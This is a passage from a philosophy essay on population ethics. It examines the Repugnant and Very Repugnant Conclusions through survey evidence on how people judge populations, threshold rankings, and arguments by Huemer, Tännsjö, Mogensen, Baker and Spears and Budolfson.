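The opponent's figures also reveal a weakness in Pummer's own argument. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so if each second of torture is as bad as 10,000 hangnails, the torture is as bad as about 630 billion hangnails, or 1.2 million years of them. A total of 128 years is about a hundredth of one per cent of that. Pummer suggests that some football fans can picture a full stadium, but even 60,000 people with a year of hangnails each would have only 5 per cent of the total. Someone who would change their mind at 1.2 million years might well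 feel no doubt at 128. However, Pummer offers his argument only to people whose confidence stays constant, and he leaves open how their reason compares with the reasons on the other side.

A simpler way to test intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion is to compare small populations, such as ten people at welfare level 100 and a thousand people at level 2. The thousand have twice as much welfare in total, and most people can picture a crowd of that size. If someone still prefers the population of ten, difficulty imagining huge numbers cannot explain the preference.

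Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, avoids this problem by arguing that extreme trade-offs, rather than large numbers as such, make our intuitions unreliable. The small example is still an extreme trade-off, since each of the ten has fifty times the welfare of each of the thousand. But if we were simply bad at judging such trade-offs, we might expect to err in both directions, and if most people are making a mistake, it is to favour quality. Gustafsson therefore has to explain why we would err so consistently in that direction. Insensitivity to number would explain it for huge populations but not for a thousand people. His argument also risks begging the question, because people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion often think that an extreme difference in quality matters in a way that a slight one doesn't. To show that they are misjudging it, we would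 need extreme trade-offs where we already know the right answer.

### Birds, wars and the age of the Earth

Whether people judge large numbers badly is partly a question for psychology, and Mogensen (2022) argues in *Against Large Number Scepticism* that the evidence so far that they do is unconvincing. Broome had suggested that people resist the theory of evolution because they cannot grasp how much time natural selection has had. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen replies that creationists care a great deal about how old the Earth is, and that they would have no reason to dispute its age if they felt that no amount of time would be enough for evolution.

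He thinks the joke about the astronomer depends on our attitudes to the distant future. We would be far more alarmed to learn that a war this century would kill five billion people than that it would kill five million. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that you would probably die in the first case, which might explain some of the alarm. But five billion deaths still seem much worse than five million if the war is on another planet, where you wouldn't be at risk.

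Large number sceptics also appeal to scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a good at about the same amount however much of it there is. In the most famous study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay each year to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But the participants also read that the two smaller numbers were less than 1% of the bird population and the largest was about 2%, so they may have been thinking about small percentages. In another study, people offered about the same amount to protect one, two or three wilderness areas out of 57, so scope insensitivity isn't limited to large numbers.

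Mogensen adds that effects this dramatic appear when different people consider each quantity separately, but not when people see the options side by side, as we do when we compare A with Z. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that these studies vary how many individuals suffer the same harm, so we can learn little from them about comparisons between harms of very different intensity. Someone can agree that 200,000 drowning birds are much worse than 2,000 and still think that no number of hangnails is as bad as torture.

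Mogensen's chapter also responds to Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton, who rely more on empirical research. He considers the limits of the brain's basic systems for number, our weaker response to each further death, and the finding that a single victim moves people more than a group does. None of this convinces him, but he does not rule out that better evidence will turn up.

Wiblin suggests that we may picture one typical person from each population, compare those two, and find that adding more people does not change the picture. Mogensen objects that we would then see no reason to save five lives rather than one. Wiblin replies that when the benefits are the same and only the numbers differ, we can easily see that five is more than one. If he is right, we would rely on the picture of a typical person mainly when one population has better lives and the other has more people, as with A and Z.

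### What people say when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested judgements about populations directly. In four of their experiments, Americans recruited online compared civilisations of different sizes. The researchers told them to assume no overpopulation or shortage of resources. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

When everyone in both civilisations was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average rating of 5.12. The average fell to 4.33 for ten million against one million, and to 3.71 for ten billion against one billion, a slight preference for the smaller population. If participants had just been unable to tell a billion from ten billion, their average should have been 4, which indicates no preference. Some of them probably just dislike enormous populations, since ratings for people with neutral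 lives also fell, from 4.65 to 3.48, and several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments despite the instructions.

In a second experiment, with 825 participants, the two civilisations had the same total happiness. One had 4,000 people at +60 and the other 6,000 at +40, on a scale from −100 to +100. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, with a rating of 2.35. When the populations were four billion and six billion, the rating was 2.25. The preference was about as strong with thousands of people as with billions, which is hard to explain if large numbers produce it.

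In the experiment closest to A and Z, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare 1,000 people at +100 with a larger population that had more total happiness but a lower average. They told some participants to go with their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Ratings below 4 favour the smaller population.

| Larger population | Total happiness compared with the smaller one | Quick answers | Considered answers |
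|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The ratings hardly changed when the population rose from 100,000 people to a billion, although participants saw both populations side by side. This could be insensitivity to number, but someone who sincerely believed that no number of lives at +50 could be better than 1,000 lives at +100 would answer the same way. However, +50 is halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable, and few philosophers who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would want to make that claim about such good lives. At least some of these participants were probably giving size too little weight.

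The last experiment is clearer evidence against the participants' intuitions. They compared a world of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a world containing the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they judged the second world better, whether they answered quickly or after reflection. Adding the extra people raises the average from −100 to −95. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than average, participants tended to say it was bad.

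The evidence suggests that many people rank populations by how well off a typical member is, even when only a few thousand people are involved. This tendency is more specific than insensitivity to number, and it leads them to a verdict that almost nobody would defend. Ranking this way also favours A over Z. The evidence fits Wiblin's hypothesis and supports an error theory better than the folded-paper example does. Thinking harder made participants somewhat less inclined to judge by the average, but it shifted their responses in the table by less than a point, and they still preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50.

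The experiments also give some support to Huemer's suggestion that we underrate lives near zero. Although the researchers defined level 0 as feeling neither good nor bad, 96 of the 622 people they recruited for the experiment in the table thought that someone at level 0 would feel extremely unhappy. The researchers left these 96 out of the main analysis, but a reader who makes the same mistake about Z will naturally find it repugnant.

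This evidence does not discredit everyone who prefers A. Parfit preferred A but would never have added tormented people to raise an average, so he was not simply ranking worlds by their averages. The comparisons in the table also did not include a population with welfare just above zero, the kind the Repugnant Conclusion concerns. The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the paper. David Reinstein, who summarised them, calls the paper a strong start but wants follow-up work before anyone is reasonably confident about what people in general think.

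### The 2021 statement

In 2021 Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, including Tännsjö and Gustafsson, published the short joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in *Utilitas*. They agree that an adequate theory of population ethics does not have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If they are right, nobody can dismiss the total view just by pointing out that it ranks Z above A.

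This claim is much weaker than the one Tännsjö and Huemer defend. It does not imply that the Repugnant Conclusion is true or that theories which avoid it are inadequate, and it does not require anyone to distrust their intuitions about large numbers. A person could accept the weaker claim, remain convinced that A is better than Z, and count this against the total view, as long as they allow that every rival theory might face a worse objection.

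## Do the defences carry over to the Very Repugnant Conclusion?

Someone who accepts that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a world of very happy people may still hesitate if the larger world also contains people in torment. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes this case as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that for any population of equally and extremely well-off people, and any number of terrible lives, a population combining those terrible lives with enough lives barely worth living would be better.

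Suppose world A contains 1 million people at welfare level 100, for a total of 100 million. A larger world, mixed Z, contains 1 million people in torment at −100 and 300 million at +1. Its total is 200 million, so the total view ranks it above A. Adding more torment doesn't change this ranking if enough people at +1 are added too. With a billion people at −100, a little over 100 billion at +1 would be enough.

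Huemer does not discuss the Very Repugnant Conclusion in his 2008 paper, but the total view he defends entails it, and so does Tännsjö's utilitarianism. It is less clear that their arguments support it. Arrhenius points out that we might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because we give suffering more moral weight than happiness.

### Where the benign addition argument stops

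The benign addition argument gets from A to Z by adding people with lives worth living, making everyone else better off, and then equalising everyone's welfare. None of these changes puts anybody in torment. To reach mixed Z we would need a change that does, and Huemer's three premises give us no reason to think such a change could be an improvement.

We can check this with an invented ranking. Anyone whose welfare is below a threshold of −50 has a shortfall equal to their distance from it, so a person at −100 has a shortfall of 50. The world with the smaller total shortfall is better. If two worlds have equal total shortfalls, the one with more total welfare is better.

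This threshold ranking satisfies the Benign Addition Principle, because making the existing people better off cannot increase anyone's shortfall, the newcomers have none, and total welfare rises. It also satisfies Non-anti-egalitarianism in the form that Huemer's proof uses, where everyone ends up at one level above the old average. If that level is −50 or higher, nobody has a shortfall, and if it is lower, the total shortfall is still smaller than before because the average has risen. For changes that make people more equal but not perfectly equal, whether the ranking satisfies the principle depends on how we measure equality. The ranking is also transitive, because it compares two numbers in a fixed order.

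Nobody in A or the ordinary Z is below −50, so the threshold ranking compares them by total welfare and puts Z above A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. But mixed Z has a total shortfall of 50 million and A has none, so A is better than mixed Z, however many people at +1 we add. The threshold ranking agrees with the total view whenever nobody's life is terrible, and we can't determine from Huemer's premises which is right when some lives are terrible.

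### Can good lives make up for terrible ones?

The argument lacks the offsetting premise, which says that enough slightly good lives can compensate for any number of terrible ones, so that adding both together leaves a world no worse. With this premise, the Very Repugnant Conclusion follows. Suppose that 200 million people at +1 would be better than A, and that another 100 million at +1 would compensate for a million at −100. Adding these last two groups to the 200 million gives us mixed Z, which is no worse than the 200 million alone and therefore better than A. If compensation takes more than 100 million people, the argument still works with a larger mixed Z.

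Huemer comes close to this premise while arguing that happy lives do not lose value as their number grows. He imagines a series of worlds in which the first has one person at −10 and a million at +10, the second has two at −10 and two million at +10, and so on. He thinks creating the people in the first world would be good, or at least not bad. Otherwise it would be bad for humanity to continue, since more than one person in a million is unhappy in every generation. Adding another group with the same mix should not be bad either. But if the value of happy lives approached a ceiling while the badness of unhappy lives kept growing, some later world would be bad. He concludes that there is no ceiling, and says in general terms that enough happy lives can always compensate for a given number of unhappy ones.

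However, his example involves only mild unhappiness. Nobody in it is below −50, so the threshold ranking also counts every world in the series as good. We would need the same judgement with −100 in place of −10. His remark about humanity's future does carry over, because some people in every generation have terrible lives, and if nothing could make up for them, it would be bad for humanity to continue. But people who hope humanity will continue are usually thinking of lives well worth living, and they may not believe that lives at +1 would be enough.

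For anyone who already accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, this difference hardly matters. Suppose that two million more people at 100 would make up for a million at −100. Adding both groups to A would then leave it no worse, with three million people at 100 and a million in torment. By the Repugnant Conclusion, some number of people at +1, say 400 million, would be better than the three million at 100. Replacing the three million with them gives a world of a million people at −100 and 400 million at +1, which is better than A.

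The replacement is an improvement only if the people in torment, whom it does not affect, make no difference to how the other groups compare. Huemer can hardly deny that they make no difference, since he finds it absurd that the value of having a child could depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were. So anyone who shares his view about unaffected people and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, but rejects the Very Repugnant Conclusion, must say that no number of excellent lives, however excellent, could make up for the terrible ones.

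Huemer can also argue for mixed Z without adding people. He believes that enough relief from mild headaches would be worth a human life. The argument starts with 301 million people at +0.5, whose total of 150.5 million exceeds A's. A million of them then fall to −100 while the others rise to +1, which produces mixed Z. The million lose 100.5 million points in total, and the others gain 150 million. Someone who accepts trades like a death for headache relief has little reason to object to this one.

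### The price of putting torment first

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) presents an argument that nothing can make up for the worst lives. Its first premise is that some number of lives of agony would be worse than any number of slightly bad lives, meaning lives that are almost worth living. Its second is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives, however large and happy. He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that betterness is transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference. It follows that even one life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. (If a thousand slightly bad lives were at least as bad as one life of agony, a million would be at least as bad as a thousand lives of agony, and so on for any number, which contradicts the first premise.) Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any group of good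 ones, a single life of agony does too.

Mogensen does not say we should accept this. He considers Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child and those who stay are complicit. If the child instead lived in a distant country, and the city had to give up its happiness to save her, he would no longer feel that letting her suffering continue was unjustified.

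He thinks the most serious problem concerns extinction. Somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life of agony, so it would apparently be better if nobody were ever born again. A defender might reply that a ranking of worlds is not enough to settle what we should do. Or they might set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. But lowering the threshold weakens the protection it was supposed to give. If we move it from −50 to −200, the million people at −100 no longer have any shortfall, and the threshold ranking places mixed Z above A.

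Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, attacks the idea that no number of mildly bad lives could be worse than enough hellish ones. Baker imagines a series of lives that contain nothing but constant pain, from a long life of agony to a one-second life that hardly hurts at all. Each life is half a second shorter than the one before, or its pain is slightly less intense. If at every step enough of the milder lives would be worse than the harsher ones, it would follow that enough one-second lives would be worse than any number of hellish ones. So anyone who denies this must accept that at some step no number of the milder lives would be worse than even one of the harsher lives. Baker finds it incredible that ten billion lives just short of hellish would not be worse than a single hellish life.

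The threshold ranking does what Baker objects to, since it prefers ten billion people at −50 to one person at −51. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, warns that arguments from a continuum are sometimes invalid. But Baker gives a proof, so an opponent has to reject one of its assumptions or accept the sudden jump. An opponent might say that pain changes in kind when it becomes unbearable. Baker replies that even if this makes a real difference to welfare, it does not make one life worse than ten billion slightly better ones.

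Baker finds it plausible that enough extreme suffering would ruin any world, but thinks that a world with one hellish life and ten trillion heavenly ones would be good overall. The threshold ranking implies otherwise. It is also hard to accept when nobody is added, because it ranks raising one person from −100 to −99 above raising a billion people from +1 to +100. Arrhenius proves that no theory can avoid a slight variation on the Very Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy four other conditions, one of which rules out putting the one person first in cases like this. A writer for the Center for Reducing Suffering answers that a theory should not favour the trade-offs that such theorems require, and that the theorems are therefore no problem for people who give priority to suffering. For them, the verdict about the billion people is a reason to accept the ranking.

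### Do we overrate torment?

The intuition that A is better than mixed Z is harder to debunk than the intuition that A is better than Z. Tännsjö's gamble, which allows for the chance of never existing, no longer clearly favours the larger world. With 301 million possible people, A gives each a 1 in 301 chance of a life at 100, for an expected welfare of 0.33. In mixed Z, existence is certain and expected welfare is 0.66, but there is a 1 in 301 chance of a life at −100. A person could reasonably prefer not to exist rather than take that risk. People following maximin, who look only at the worst outcome, would choose A, since never existing is better than torment.

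Our difficulty with large numbers may well lead us to undervalue the combined small benefits to the 300 million people at +1, but it may also lead us to undervalue the suffering of the million people at −100. We can avoid the problem by comparing an empty world with a world of 102 people, one at −100 and the rest at +1. The total view ranks the second world higher, because its total is +1 and the empty world's is 0. Many people would probably prefer the empty world, even though 102 people are few enough to picture.

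Gustafsson's suspicion of extreme trade-offs applies even to this small case, but it leaves open whether we give torment too much weight or too little. Huemer's point that we easily misjudge lives near zero still applies to the people at +1. If we wrongly imagine their lives as bad, mixed Z will look worse than it is. But an error of a few points would barely change our assessment of a life at −100.

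Experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a population by its typical member. If so, they should hardly notice the torment in mixed Z, because fewer than 1 in 300 people there suffer it. This tendency therefore cannot explain why the Very Repugnant Conclusion seems worse than the original. To discredit that intuition, Huemer would need some reason to think that we exaggerate how bad torment is. A vivid description might make us exaggerate it, but most of us have never been in prolonged agony and may just as easily underestimate it.

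Huemer's test for revising an intuition also gives a less clear result here. The intuition that A is better than mixed Z is compatible with his three premises, as the threshold ranking shows, unlike the intuition about the ordinary Z. But it does conflict with the widespread belief that enough good lives would make humanity's future worthwhile despite some terrible ones.

### Tännsjö's slightly bad lives

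Tännsjö replies directly to the Very Repugnant Conclusion in his 2020 paper, where he also complains that its name is a slur. Applying his principle of unrestricted instantiation, he again supposes that an ordinary life adds up to +1 over 80 years. The people with very negative welfare have similar lives that add up to −1 every 80 years, but they live for many hundreds of years, so their total is very negative even though they are never in agony. Tännsjö does not see how including such people makes the conclusion any more repugnant.

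He is probably right about this version, but 800 years of such a life come to only −10. To reach −100, a person would have to live for 8,000 years. More importantly, the Very Repugnant Conclusion covers every kind of terrible life, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, as with the original Repugnant Conclusion. If A is better than every world that combines a million people in agony with lives barely worth living, then the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false, even if it seems harmless when the bad lives are long and only mildly unhappy.

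Tännsjö grants that the conclusion may seem repugnant to people who have intense suffering in mind. He treats this as a separate concern about how bad suffering is at a given moment. He says we could allow for it by giving suffering more weight the more intense it is, and he thinks this weight should increase gradually, without giving any suffering absolute priority.

But extra weight of this kind does not avoid the conclusion. Suppose we multiply the weight of each life at −100 by a thousand. The million people in torment then count for −100 billion, and a little more than 100 billion people at +1 are enough to make mixed Z better than A. Any finite weight only raises the number of good lives required. Arrhenius suggests that we could reject the harder conclusion by giving suffering more weight, but the weight would have to be so great that no number of slightly good lives could outweigh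 the suffering, which brings back the problems with the threshold ranking.

Tännsjö is not sure that even the gradual weighting is defensible. He suggests that if we also give extra weight to higher pleasures, such as good music and friendship, the two adjustments may sometimes cancel out. They would not cancel out in a mixed Z whose better-off people have only muzak and potatoes.

One way to make the Very Repugnant Conclusion less disturbing is to separate what would be better from what we ought to do. Baker is willing to entertain the idea that creating enough barely good lives would be better than relieving extreme suffering, but not that we ought to create them and leave existing people to suffer. It is harder for Tännsjö to give this reply, because he links what is better closely to what we ought to do. His exceptions for killing and promise-breaking do not help, since someone can create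 new people and leave others in agony without killing anyone or breaking a promise.

### Do rival theories avoid it?

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that we cannot hold conclusions like this against the total view in particular, because its rivals imply them too. Philosophers usually compare A and Z as if nobody else existed, but any real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. Once we include these people, many theories that seemed to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion imply versions of it.

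The average view is the clearest example. Suppose 100 million people elsewhere are at −10 whatever we do. Adding the million people from A raises average welfare to about −8.9, while adding the people from mixed Z raises it to about −2. So on the average view, we should create a million people in torment and 300 million at +1 rather than only a million very happy people. Spears and Budolfson prove that the average view can give the same kind of verdict even when all the unaffected people have lives worth living.

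Their main theorem covers theories on which the fate of any fixed group matters less and less to the overall assessment as the rest of the population grows, provided the theories meet some modest conditions about good and bad lives. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, reach a similar result for theories on which an extra life adds less value when there are already many people. These results give a critic who rejects the total view only because of its repugnant conclusions a reason to reject its rivals as well. But the results do not make mixed Z any better, and someone who is sure that A is better can conclude that all these theories are wrong.

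Spears and Budolfson also prove a broader result, in which tiny benefits to existing people can take the place of new lives at +1. This result covers critical-level theories and some theories that give priority to the worst off. It does not cover the threshold ranking, because it assumes that a very small change in welfare cannot reverse a comparison, and under that ranking a fall from −50 to −51 can. The threshold ranking does sometimes favour creating a person in torment to give others tiny benefits, but only if those others are in torment themselves. If a thousand people at −100 each rose to −99.9, their total shortfall would fall by 100, while one new person at −100 would add only 50. Preferring this outcome to the creation of some very happy people seems much less repugnant than preferring mixed Z to A.
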